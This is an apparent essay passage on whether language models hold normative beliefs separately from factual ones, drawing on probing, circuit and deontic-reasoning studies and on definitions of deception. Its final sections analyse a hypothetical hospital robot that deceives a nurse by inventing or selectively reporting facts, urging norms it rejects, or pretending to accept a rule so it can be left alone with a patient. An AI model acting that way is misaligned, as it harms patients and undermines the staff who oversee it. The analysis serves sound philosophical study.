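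The results cover only models whose developers publish both versions, which excludes GPT-5.5 and the Claude models. They also seem to conflict with the finding that the Claude models readily predicted discrimination in Bhargava and colleagues' scenarios. Perhaps the second stage of training does less harm when the unflattering fact is well documented, as hiring discrimination is, and more when a model has to work out how an annoyed stranger will respond in the sixth round.

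### Reasoning with "ought"

A model could answer both questions well and still reason badly from the norms it is given. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing two uses of words like "must". In "she must take her pills", the word expresses an obligation. In "she must be asleep, since the light is off", it is an epistemic modal, expressing how certain something is given the evidence. The two uses follow similar rules, in that what is obligatory is permitted, just as what is certain is possible.

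They tested five models, all older than those in Bhargava and colleagues' benchmark, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. GPT-4o, the best of the five, had trouble with particular patterns of inference rather than with norms in general. On inferences from one premise it got 84% right with norms and 94% with epistemic modals, but on arguments with two premises it got 78% right with norms and 63% with epistemic modals. The examples below are set on the ward, and the score given for each is GPT-4o's on benchmark problems of the same form.

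| Inference | Expected verdict | GPT-4o correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You may not read her letters, so you aren't required to read them. | valid | 100% |
| You must report falls, so you may report falls. | valid | 57% |
| All night nurses must sign the log. Mia isn't required to sign it. So Mia isn't a night nurse. | valid | 67% |
| You must post the letter, so you must post it or burn it. | invalid | 40% |

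The first two inferences are logically equivalent, so a consistent reasoner would accept both or neither. But part of the inconsistency comes from the test's wording. Ozeki and colleagues sometimes express permission as "you can choose to", and GPT-4o rejected the inference from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health". Most careful readers would reject it too, because "you can choose to" suggests that an act is optional, not just permissible.

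The last row is Alf Ross's puzzle, where the expected verdict is debatable. Ozeki and colleagues count the inference as invalid because people find it absurd, but it is valid in standard deontic logic, and GPT-4o mostly accepted it. When the prompt included one worked example of each pattern, GPT-4o rejected the inference every time, though it may only have copied the example.

GPT-4o did especially badly on another fallacy, denying the antecedent, which would matter more on a hospital ward. Suppose a robot must call a nurse if a patient refuses her dose, and the patient hasn't refused. It would be a mistake to conclude that the robot needn't call a nurse, because the patient may have fallen out of bed.

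The models' accuracy also depended on whether the norms were sensible. On one-premise inferences, GPT-4o got 94% right when the statements agreed with common sense and 72% when they didn't, as with "It is not obligatory to care for your children". People make the same kind of mistake. It would be a problem for a robot whenever somebody asks what follows from a rule the robot doesn't accept, such as another hospital's policy, because its sense of what is reasonable may distort its answer to a purely factual question.

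### How models word an obligation

Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, counted how often people and models use words of obligation such as "must", "should", "have to" and "need to". In stories written from the same 150 prompts, people used these words 25.7 times per 10,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used them 9.7 times and GPT-4o 7.6 times. In replies to requests for personal advice and moral judgment, people used them about 50 times per 10,000 words, and eleven models, including GPT-5, used them 13 to 34 times.

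The gap between people and models varies by word. In news-style narratives and answers to questions, people wrote "have to" three times as often as the models and "should" about a third more often, while the models used "must" and "need to" slightly more than people. Hart and colleagues think models tend to use the language of instructions and official documents rather than the language people use to tell each other what to do.

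Counting words can't show which obligations a model accepts. "You need to report this" and "you have to report this" may express the same duty. The counts also include "must" when it expresses an inference, so "she must be asleep" counts as language of obligation.

Hart and colleagues consider two explanations. One is that models learn mainly from formal, edited writing, which uses words such as "have to" less than everyday writing does. The other is that developers then train them to sound measured and polite. Models from different developers show the same gap, which fits the first explanation, but they have also all been through some version of the second stage of training. The pairs of base and aligned models that Shapira and colleagues collected could help separate the two explanations. If a base model used "have to" as often as people do and its aligned version didn't, the formal training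 text would not be the cause.

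## Are factual and normative judgments separate inside language models?

A language model's answers alone can't show whether it holds two kinds of belief, but its internal activity offers further evidence. Researchers can record this activity in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For several years they have looked for how a model marks a statement as true, and more recently for the parts it uses to judge conduct.

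### How a probe finds a truth direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers, drawing in information from earlier tokens. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. The list for a sentence's last token reflects the whole sentence. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict one property of the sentence, such as its truth, from that list.

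Suppose the list had only two numbers, and that true sentences produced lists close to (3, 1) and false sentences lists close to (1, 1). The step from the average false sentence to the average true one is then (2, 0), and this step is the truth direction. We can classify a new sentence by how far its list lies along that direction, without looking at its words. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fit the direction to labelled sentences with the formula

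p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the list of numbers for the sentence, μ is the average of these lists over the training sentences, and w is the truth direction. The product measures how far the sentence lies along w, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

Researchers usually report a probe's performance as an AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and ranking every pair the wrong way round scores 0. Because a probe has thousands of numbers to work with, it might find patterns that the model never learned. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by replacing the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. On statements about animals, probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the trained model but only 0.50 to 0.58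 on the randomized one, so the truth direction must come from the model's training.

In the best-known early work, *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on sentences that compare the sizes of two numbers and tested them on sentences about what Spanish words mean in English. In their two larger models, the probes were right more than 95% of the time. Pushing the model's activity along the direction they had found also made the model more likely to call a false statement true.

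A probe could achieve such results by picking up on wording, but a recent check makes this unlikely in most cases. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the words alone and gave it the same test. It got 49% of the Spanish sentences right, compared with 97% for the 2023 probes. The paper also found a case where the probes failed. When trained only on "larger than" sentences and tested on "smaller than" sentences, the probe on the 13-billion-parameter model was right 7% of the time, and the word classifier was never right. Presumably both had learned to label a sentence true when its first number was big, which is the opposite of the correct rule for "smaller than" sentences.

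Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a language model might learn to mark statements as true without being trained to do so. In their account, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so a model that can tell which kind of text it is reading will predict the next word better. When they trained a very small model on text with this property, it first memorised individual facts and then, after much more training, began to separate true statements from false ones. Norms probably cluster in the same way, since a writer who thinks patients may refuse treatment is likely to hold certain other views about hospitals. If so, the same pressure to predict text could teach a model to mark a norm as accepted by this sort of writer, which is a fact about the writer.

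### Where truth directions fail

Probes trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" often fail on sentences like "Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found an AUROC close to 0 on the negated sentences, so the probe was calling nearly all the true ones false. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had proposed an explanation in 2024. They modelled the activity for a statement as

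a = μ + τ·t<sub>G</sub> + τ·p·t<sub>P</sub>

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The model thus has a general truth direction, t<sub>G</sub>, and a second direction, t<sub>P</sub>, that reverses when the sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns the sum t<sub>G</sub> + t<sub>P</sub>. On negated sentences, truth moves the activity by t<sub>G</sub> − t<sub>P</sub> instead. If the two directions are at right angles, the probe's verdicts flip whenever t<sub>P</sub> is the longer one.

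Poulis and colleagues found that t<sub>P</sub> dominates in the early layers. At layer 7 it accounted for about 38% of the variation connected with truth, and t<sub>G</sub> for about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and t<sub>G</sub> accounted for more after that. The remedy is to train the probe on affirmative and negated sentences together. *Social Priors* (2026) did this with Qwen3-32B and reached an AUROC of 1.0 on both types. Even then, the probe was far from a reliable lie detector. On new statements, a threshold strict enough to accept only 1% of the false ones typically accepted half of the true ones.

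Results also depend on how capable the model is. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did no better than chance on any topic in the weakest model, Llama-2-7B, but beat chance on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures came from the models, not the probes.

Poulis and colleagues found that probes can detect truth in early layers for simple facts but only in much later layers for arithmetic, and that they struggle when a statement takes several steps to check. A probe trained on lists of two cities ("exactly 2 of the following cities are in France") reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a sentence also changed the truth direction, and for simple facts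 the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one. The models they tested were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

The surrounding text can also shift a probe's reading. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) told models that a picture showed four children playing in water, then presented the claim that the children were wet. The first sentence generally changed the probes' readings, as it should, but the readings often also changed when that sentence was about something else or consisted of random characters. If a hospital used such a probe on its robot, a note about the lunch menu might change the reading for "the patient has had her dose".

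### Could a normative judgment count as a belief?

Finding a direction in a language model's activations that separates true sentences from false ones doesn't show that the model believes anything. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. They had factual claims in mind, but we can ask whether a normative judgment could meet the same criteria.

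**Accuracy** is the hardest requirement to apply to norms. The probe's readings must be mostly correct on claims that the model should know and whose truth we know ourselves. Similarly, an interpreter of an unknown language starts with sentences about whether it is raining and leaves monetary policy for later. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "humans have free will" because there is no settled answer to check the probe against, and most normative claims that people want to know about would be excluded for the same reason.

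A researcher could label uncontroversial norms, marking "nobody ought to torture children for fun" as correct and its opposite as incorrect. But the labels would record what people accept, so the probe might learn to detect "most people think so", which is a norm-proposition. Herrmann and Levinstein see the same danger with facts, because on usable datasets "true" tends to coincide with "true and believed by most Westerners". With facts, we can separate the two by adding popular mistakes, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains. To do the same with norms, we would need an act that most people accept but that is wrong, and a way to show it's wrong without relying on anyone's moral opinion. Past approval of slavery helps only a little, since it separates what people accepted then from what they accept now.

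One response is to replace accuracy with a criterion that suits norms better. Accuracy is on the list because a model's true beliefs help explain why it does well. Normative beliefs are supposed to explain what an agent decides, so we could instead require that the probe's readings match the norms the model follows in its decisions. This criterion needs no moral labels, and an expressivist could accept it. A cognitivist would object that a state is a belief because it can be wrong about something, and that the new criterion leaves this out.

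**Coherence** is easier, because we can test it without knowing any of the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't be confident both that it is and that it isn't. One method, which Schouten and colleagues describe, even trains probes without labels, by requiring that the scores for a claim and its denial add up to 1:

p(x<sup>+</sup>) + p(x<sup>−</sup>) = 1

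For norms, the denial of "I ought to bring the paper" has to be "it's not the case that I ought to". If researchers used "I ought not to", the probe would misread every optional act, because a coherent robot rejects both claims about such an act and both scores should be near 0. With the right denial, a normative judgment can meet the coherence criterion as well as a factual one can. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that coherence alone proves little, since "a sentence that most Westerners believe" behaves much like "a true sentence". So would "a rule in this hospital's code" if the code is consistent.

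**Uniformity** requires the same reading method to work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. For norms, this would mean that a single direction marks both "refusals must be respected" and "guests should greet their host" as accepted. A stricter version would require the truth direction for cities to work for norms too. If it didn't, the model might still have normative beliefs, but it would store them differently from its factual ones. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement and expect the standard for meeting it to change as methods improve.

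**Use** means that the model relies on the representation in deciding what to write. In one of their examples, someone leaving the house in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers alter the model's activity so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" reads as false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the belief. Researchers could run a normative version by altering the activity for "refusals must be respected" until it reads as rejected. If the model uses that belief, it should then recommend giving a drug to a patient who has refused it, while still answering correctly that she refused.

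### One circuit for many kinds of verdict

A probe for moral subject matter would not find a state that tracks a model's moral verdicts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained probes to distinguish sentences about care, fairness, loyalty and similar concerns from neutral sentences. Such a probe may give "stealing is wrong" and "stealing is fine" the same score because both are about morality. To find out how a model reaches a verdict, researchers have to examine what changes inside the model when its verdict changes.

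Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, did this in 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They asked whether models have separate machinery for moral judgment. A model's continuation of "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" could depend on the moral content, on the fact that the sentence judges someone's conduct, or just on the word "morally". To separate these, they wrote pairs of phrases that differ by one to three tokens, one phrase better than the other:

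| Kind of pair | What both phrases are about | Better phrase has | Worse phrase has |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral | a child crying at a playground | comforting | mocking |
| Prudence | the tent for a first camping trip | inspecting | forgetting |
| Etiquette | the host of a party, on arrival | greeting | avoiding |
| Evidence | a surprising statistic that someone will cite | verifying | trusting |
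| Descriptive | a harvest and the weather before it | steady rain | severe drought |

Another group concerned taste, such as trimming versus hacking a hedge. Five people who didn't know the study's purpose rated 242 pairs. Liga and colleagues kept the 227 on which at least four of the five agreed with the intended category and the intended choice of better version. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 involved another kind of norm and 40 were descriptive.

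Each phrase appeared in a prompt that ended in "is morally" or "is". The score was the total probability the model gave to 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", minus the total for 14 disapproving ones. Liga and colleagues then tested attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They ran the model on "mocking a crying child", but replaced the output of one head with its output for "comforting a crying child". If the score rose, that head accounted for some of the difference between the two phrases. They repeated this for every head and every pair, and divided each head's effect by the total for all heads on that pair.

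Ten attention heads in each model had already been identified using an earlier set of moral prompts. If these heads were specific to morality, they should matter more for moral pairs than for other pairs. The table compares the heads' share of the effect across kinds of pair, averaged over the 14 models, with uncertainty ranges in brackets.

| Share of the ten heads on… | With "morally" | Without |
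| --- | --- | --- |
| moral pairs ÷ pairs about other norms | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) | 0.90 (0.84–0.96) |
| other norms ÷ descriptive pairs about things | 1.19 (1.13–1.26) | 1.21 (1.14–1.28) |
| other norms ÷ descriptive pairs about people | 1.11 (1.04–1.19) | 1.00 (0.92–1.09) |

The heads carry the same share for cruelty as for bad manners, even though Liga and colleagues selected them on moral prompts, which should have favoured morality. The models also depend on these heads. When the researchers replaced the heads' output with its average, the preference for the better phrase shrank by about 23% on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of everyday situations that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable, the same change removed 37 to 39% of the difference between the two classes. Removing ten random heads caused a loss of 1 to 3%.

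The models can identify which standard applies. Given a phrase followed by "is a matter of" and a few worked examples, they picked the standard the annotators had chosen 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This information has only a small effect on the verdict. When Liga and colleagues removed the direction associated with moral words from the eight smallest models, the preference on moral pairs fell by 2 to 11% in seven of them, and the preference on other pairs fell less or not at all. Similarly, a nurse might know that forcing pills on someone is a moral matter and that eating soup with a fork isn't, yet reach both verdicts in much the same way.

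The ten heads carry about a fifth more of the effect for norms than for descriptive pairs about things, like the harvest. This may not mean that the heads specialise in judging conduct. Liga and colleagues also wrote descriptive pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads carried the same share of the effect for these as for norms. So at least part of the difference depends on whether a pair is about people or things, rather than on whether anyone did something right or wrong.

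This study compares judgments of conduct with judgments of outcomes, so it does not show that models process facts and norms together, though it is easily misread that way. Each descriptive pair contrasts a better situation with a worse one, and both are possible. A drought harvest is worse than a rainy one, for example, but "there was a drought" may well be true. An expressivist could regard both kinds of judgment as evaluations.

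Liga and colleagues did include one control that involves a plain fact, in which they gave the models two phrases and asked which one contained a particular word. Removing the ten heads did little harm on this task, about as much as removing random heads. When the models had to choose the better option, removing the ten heads reduced their preference by more than a fifth, though in at least half the models this was not clearly worse than the most harmful random removal. This hints that the heads are used for evaluation rather than for every kind of question, but finding a word in a phrase is very different from judging a fact about the world, such as whether a patient has had her dose.

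### From facts to verdicts

The most direct test is to train a probe on factual judgments and try it on normative ones, or the reverse. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five types of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical claims, claims about fiction ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical verdicts. For the ethical verdicts, they gave the model short scenarios from ETHICS, such as someone telling a jury the correct information, and had it reply either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

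Probes trained on any one of the five types worked well on the others, so a probe trained only on facts could tell correct ethical verdicts from incorrect ones, and one trained only on ethical verdicts could identify true statements. Wording can't easily explain this, since "This is wrong" is the right reply to one scenario and the wrong reply to another. Ying and colleagues also found a single direction that separated correct from incorrect statements of every type with at least 85% accuracy. After removing the shared directions, they still found others that worked for one type but did little better than chance on the rest. This evidence suggests that ethical verdicts and facts have partly shared and partly separate representations.

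A cognitivist might take the shared direction as a sign that the model treats "this is wrong" as another claim that can be true. But the direction may only mark replies that most people would accept, since the ETHICS labels record what people generally think about the scenarios. Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that false statements became the expected ones, and scored the probes on whether they picked out the expected statements. A probe that followed truth would have scored near 0, and one that followed expectation near 1. The probes trained on the other types scored about 0.55, so they followed neither reliably.

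Models may also make little use of the shared direction. Ying and colleagues added various directions to a smaller model's activity while it answered 1,024 factual questions. Most of the directions specific to one type slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, whereas the shared one slightly weakened it. They suggest that a probe can read the shared direction even though the model's answers depend on the specific ones. If so, the shared direction falls short on use, at least for factual questions. They did not test its effect on ethical verdicts.

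An expressivist can accept all of this. On Yalcin's version of expressivism, factual and normative sentences have the same type of content and people accept both, so we would expect a common mark for "accepted". A state is normative because of what it does, and a probe doesn't measure that.

### The experiment that is still missing

No published study seems to have run the cross-test on sentences with "ought", in a way that separates the model's own norms from its knowledge of other people's. It would need short stories in which the facts and the rules vary independently. In one, a nurse asks a patient before giving him a drug, and the ward requires this. In another she asks although the ward doesn't require it, and in two more she doesn't ask. Each story could be followed by three claims:

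| Claim | What settles the right answer |
| --- | --- |
| The nurse asked the patient first. | The events of the story |
| The ward's rules require nurses to ask first. | The ward's rules |
| Nurses ought to ask first. | The norm that the model itself follows |

The last label is the hardest to determine. The researchers could put the model in charge of the drug in separate conversations and record what it does under both kinds of rules, rather than asking people what is right. Some of the stories would need to include norms that the model follows but a particular ward rejects, because otherwise the last two claims would always get the same label.

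The researchers would then train a probe on the first claim and test it on the other two, and repeat this in the other direction. Given the earlier failures, they would also have to use several layers, include negated sentences in training, and compare the results with a classifier that uses only the words. The negated "ought" sentences should come in two forms ("ought not" and "it's not the case that they ought"), and some should describe optional acts, to check whether the model can represent a third status, neither required nor forbidden.

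If the probe for events worked on the ward's rules but failed on the model's own norms, the model would be storing other people's norms as facts and its own norms differently. If the probe worked on all three, the model would be marking everything it accepts in the same way, and researchers would have to intervene to see whether the underlying states are separate. They could change the activity for "the patient refused" so that it reads as false, and separately do the same for "refusals must be respected". Either change should lead the model to give the drug, but only the first should make it deny that the patient refused. If the second also did, changing the norm would have changed the facts, and the model's two kinds of belief would not be separate in the way a technician needs.

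Outsiders could run this test on open-weight models today. A probe needs access to a model's internal activity, so only the companies that train the strongest closed models could run it on those models.

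## Can one agent deceive another about what ought to be done?

If the hospital robot's own rule is to respect refusals, but it tells a nurse "you ought to give her the drug anyway", whether it deceives the nurse depends on what deception is and on whether a norm can be false.

### Lying and deceiving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Thomas Carson loosens the last condition, requiring only that deceivers not believe what they get others to believe. Suppose a bridge is dangerous, and Michael, who has no idea whether it is safe, convinces Gertrude that it is. He seems to have deceived her, even though he doesn't believe that the bridge is dangerous.

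On the traditional definition, to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false, and nobody need be deceived. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing that he is elsewhere. The comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving the guards about the comrade's location.

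People can also deceive without lying. When a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her ex this week, she might answer that the ex has been ill for a fortnight. This is true, but she went out with the ex last night, so she has deceived her boyfriend if he concludes that they haven't met. People can also deceive without making a statement, by packing a bag as though going on holiday, asking a question or giving an order.

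The traditional definition of lying requires the listener to be a person, so a nurse who thinks of the robot as just a machine can't lie to it. She can still deceive it, because the definition of deception covers anything that can have beliefs. Some philosophers add that the false belief must come from evidence the deceiver supplies. On that view, a technician who changes "ought not" to "ought" in the robot's table of norms hasn't deceived it. Internet trolls who teach it the same norm by pretending to accept that norm themselves may have deceived it.

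### Acting as though something is true

To define deception for machines, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, equate belief with acceptance, which roughly means acting as though one knew that something was true. On their definition, an agent believes a proposition φ if

1. it acts as though it knew that φ was true, and
2. it would have acted differently if it had known that φ was false.

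An agent S deceives an agent T about φ if S intends to bring about T's decision, T falsely believes φ, and S doesn't believe φ.

In one of their examples, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller can see which. It defends or retreats, and a target then decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

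Suppose the target attacks only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller then gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating, so it defends. A strong signaller also defends, so the target never attacks. The target acts as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, and it would attack if it knew the signaller was weak, so it believes the signaller is strong. When the signaller is weak, this belief is false, and the signaller has deceived the target because it defended only to prevent an attack.

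The test has a strange consequence for agents that always do the same thing. The signaller defends whatever its type, so it doesn't count as believing that it is strong even when it is. Similarly, suppose a robot that wants every dose given tells nurses that anyone who refuses is confused. Its faulty sensors may indicate that a patient is confused when he isn't, but it would have said he was confused anyway. By this test the robot doesn't believe what it says, so its false statement counts as deception. Some people would call that an honest error, though a speaker who would say the same thing whatever the facts were has a weak claim to honesty.

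φ cannot be a norm in Ward and colleagues' model. They build propositions from statements that a variable in the game has a certain value, such as "the signaller's type is strong", and no variable has the value "nobody ought to attack the weak". The closest thing to a norm in the model is the target's utility function, which assigns points to outcomes. A target that came to think such attacks wrong would have a different utility function and so would be playing a different game, but the model would show no change in its beliefs.

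A modeller can easily add a variable for whether the ward's code requires staff to treat pain, because a statement about the code is a norm-proposition, and a robot can deceive a nurse about what a document requires. The modeller can just as easily add a variable N for whether staff really ought to treat pain. Bradley and List's pairs already have a place for N, and we can ask what a nurse would do if she knew that N was "yes". But the definition also requires the nurse's belief to be false, so N must have an actual value. In Gibbard's pairs of worlds and rulebooks, one world is actual, but a rulebook can be actual only if there are normative facts. The model can therefore include deception about a norm only if the modeller assumes that some rulebook is correct.

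### Definitions without intention

Other definitions don't require the deceiver to have beliefs or intentions, since philosophers dispute whether machines have either. In a 2024 survey of AI deception, Peter Park and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A chatbot that misinforms people because agreeing with them earns high ratings is deceptive on this definition, whatever it believes. But the beliefs it causes must still be false, so the definition raises the same problem about norms.

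Christian Tarsney's 2025 definition of deception avoids the problem. As Thormann explains in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Tarsney calls a statement deceptive about a question if it tends to move listeners away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. The definition doesn't require anything to be false, so it can apply to questions such as whether staff ought to respect refusals. An expressivist could use it too, because people can reflect on their plans.

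The drawback is that the standard depends on the listener. Max, the Mafia man in Harman's example, might still think after full reflection that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people. Anyone who persuaded him otherwise would then have made a deceptive statement.

In a 2026 draft, Thormann objects that definitions like Tarsney's don't reliably distinguish deception from error. Suppose Mary's phone shows the wrong day, and she tells John on a Monday that it's Tuesday. When he mocks her, she shows him the phone to make him stop, and he believes her. Mary has made an honest mistake, but she has moved John away from what he would believe if he had all the information. Thormann grants that Tarsney set out to define deceptive statements, not deliberate deception, which Thormann calls strategic.

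Thormann keeps the structure of the traditional definition but replaces beliefs and desires with simpler states, "g-beliefs" and "g-desires". Together these produce behaviour that tends to bring about what the agent g-desires if what it g-believes is true, and different combinations must produce different behaviour. Even a thermostat with an adjustable target has them. To deceive strategically, an agent must

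- get another agent to g-believe something false,
- g-believe that it is false,
- g-desire that the other agent g-believe it, and
- g-believe that its own behaviour will have this effect.

A thermostat can't deceive anyone under this definition, because it has no g-beliefs about what anyone else g-believes. The definition requires a deceiver to have something like factual beliefs about the listener's mind. It also requires a falsehood, so it applies to norms only if norms can be false.

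### Five ways to change a nurse's mind

Suppose the patient in room 14 is clear-headed and has refused her drug, and the robot's records show both facts. The nurse accepts the rule that staff must respect refusals unless the patient is confused. The robot has a target for doses given and wants the patient to get the drug. The table shows what counts as lying or deceiving under the traditional definitions, assuming the nurse believes the robot.

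| What the robot does | Example | Does it lie? | Does it deceive the nurse? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invents a fact | "She doesn't know where she is." | yes | yes |
| Selects true facts | "She got the date wrong this morning." | no | yes, if the nurse concludes that the patient is confused |
| Sincerely teaches a wrong norm | "Refusals don't matter." | no | no |
| Urges a norm that it rejects | "Refusals don't matter." | only if it believes the norm false | about itself, if it means to; about refusals, only if norms can be false |
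| Claims to accept a norm that it rejects | "I accept the rule about refusals." | yes | yes |

**Inventing a fact** is ordinary lying. The robot relies on a norm-proposition, that the nurse accepts an exception for confused patients, and falsely tells her that this patient is confused. Her rule stays the same, but she concludes that she ought to give the drug, which is wrong by that rule. An expressivist can agree, because she planned to override refusals only from confused patients and is about to override one from a patient who isn't confused. So one agent can deceive another about what ought to be done in a particular case, whatever norms turn out to be. The dispute is about whether an agent can deceive another about the norm itself.

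A robot can deceive a nurse by selecting true facts. For example, it might report that a patient got the date wrong so that the nurse will think the patient is confused. It leaves out that she made the mistake because she had just woken up, and that she answered every question correctly an hour later. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites research in which language models misled readers about proposed laws with literally accurate wording.

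The robot can also change the nurse's mind by choosing which facts to mention, without giving her a false belief. Suppose it describes at length what a missed dose might do and doesn't mention the side effects, which she already knows. She gives the patient's health more weight and decides to override the refusal. She believes nothing false about the patient, so the robot hasn't deceived her about the facts. If we think it has wronged her, we need to use another word, such as "manipulated", or make a normative claim about how much weight the refusal deserved.

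**Sincerely teaching a wrong norm** is neither lying nor deceiving. Suppose trolls have taught the robot that refusals don't matter, and it passes this on to a trainee. Ward and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a tennis umpire who sees correctly 99% of the time makes a wrong call in good faith. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, who allow that people can deceive by mistake, would say that the robot deceives the trainee if the norm is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that people can lie to each other through a machine, as when someone enters false answers at a cash machine. Trolls who taught the robot a norm they reject may likewise have lied to the trainee through it.

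**Urging a norm that it rejects** is the hard case. Suppose the robot accepts that staff must respect refusals, and would leave the tray outside if acting alone, but tells the nurse that refusals don't matter. On the traditional definition, this is a lie only if the robot believes that what it said is false. A cognitivist can easily say that it does. But speakers who think a sentence is neither true nor false can't believe it is false, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they can't lie by stating it.

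Chisholm and Feehan's definition of lying is too broad, though it seems to help because it also covers statements the speaker believes not to be true. A nurse who thinks that no norm is true or false may still be firmly committed to respecting refusals. When she tells a trainee that refusals must be respected, she states something she believes not to be true, and the trainee can reasonably assume that she believes it. On this definition, she lies every time she gives moral advice. The relevant difference between her and the robot is that she accepts the norm she urges.

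The robot does cause one plainly factual false belief, that it accepts what it says. Chisholm and Feehan think that liars normally try to convey that they believe what they say, and a nurse who hears "refusals don't matter" will likewise assume that the robot accepts this. If the robot wants her to assume it, because she is more likely to follow advice that seems sincere, then it has deceived her about itself, even if norms have no truth value. It has not deceived her if they both know that it is playing devil's advocate in a training exercise.

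**Claiming to accept a norm one rejects** is a lie on every view. Suppose the robot thinks refusals don't matter, but tells the nurse that it accepts the rule about refusals so that she will leave it alone with the patient. Its claim is about the robot, just as "Karli thinks shoes are optional" is about Karli. We can therefore call the claim false without knowing whether refusals matter, as long as we have an account of what it takes for a robot to accept a norm. Checking whether the robot does accept it is another problem.

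### When is a belief about a norm false?

Suppose the robot urges the norm it rejects, and the nurse comes to believe that refusals don't matter. The robot has deceived her about itself. Whether it has also deceived her about refusals depends on whether her new belief is false.

For a moral realist, the claim that refusals don't matter is false if they do matter, whatever anyone thinks. The traditional definition of deception then applies as it does to facts about the patient. If refusals didn't matter after all, the robot would have lied to the nurse but accidentally taught her the truth, as in Sartre's story.

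Many expressivists also call norms true and false, but by "it's true that refusals must be respected" they mean only that refusals must be respected. Calling the nurse's belief false therefore rejects her norm, so "the robot deceived her about refusals" is partly a normative claim. Suppose a doctor and a consultant agree about everything the robot said, accepted and intended. The consultant, who thinks that refusals must be respected, can say that the robot deceived the nurse. The doctor, who thinks that refusals don't matter, will say that the robot was insincere but led the nurse to the right view. An inquiry could establish the insincerity from the evidence, but not whether the doctor or the consultant is right about refusals. A realist would expect the same deadlock, but would add that one of them is mistaken about a fact.

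On the third view, norms have no truth value in any sense. Bertrand Russell, in a passage quoted in Woods's *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox* (2014), compares "Beauty is good" with a wish that everybody loved the beautiful. He thinks the sentence asserts nothing, so nothing could be evidence for or against it. If Russell is right, the nurse has no false belief about refusals, and nobody can deceive her about them in the traditional sense.

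The robot's advice could still be criticized as insincere. Woods points out that "Go Red Sox! I don't support the Red Sox" sounds incoherent, though a cheer is neither true nor false. Someone who hates the team but cheers to fit in with the people around him is insincere, because he expresses an attitude he doesn't have. He also leads them to believe, falsely, that he is a fan. Insincerity therefore requires an attitude that the speaker can have or lack, but the words that express it needn't be true or false.

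### What does a moral claim express?

To apply this to "refusals don't matter", we have to know which attitude the sentence expresses, because a sincere speaker must have that attitude. Philosophers test for this with a puzzle that G. E. Moore noticed. "It's raining, but I don't believe that it's raining" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that asserting the first half commits the speaker to believing it, and in the second half the speaker denies believing it.

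Expressivists often say that a moral claim expresses disapproval in the same way that other claims express belief. Their reply to Pettit, that expressing an attitude is different from reporting it, relies on this parity.

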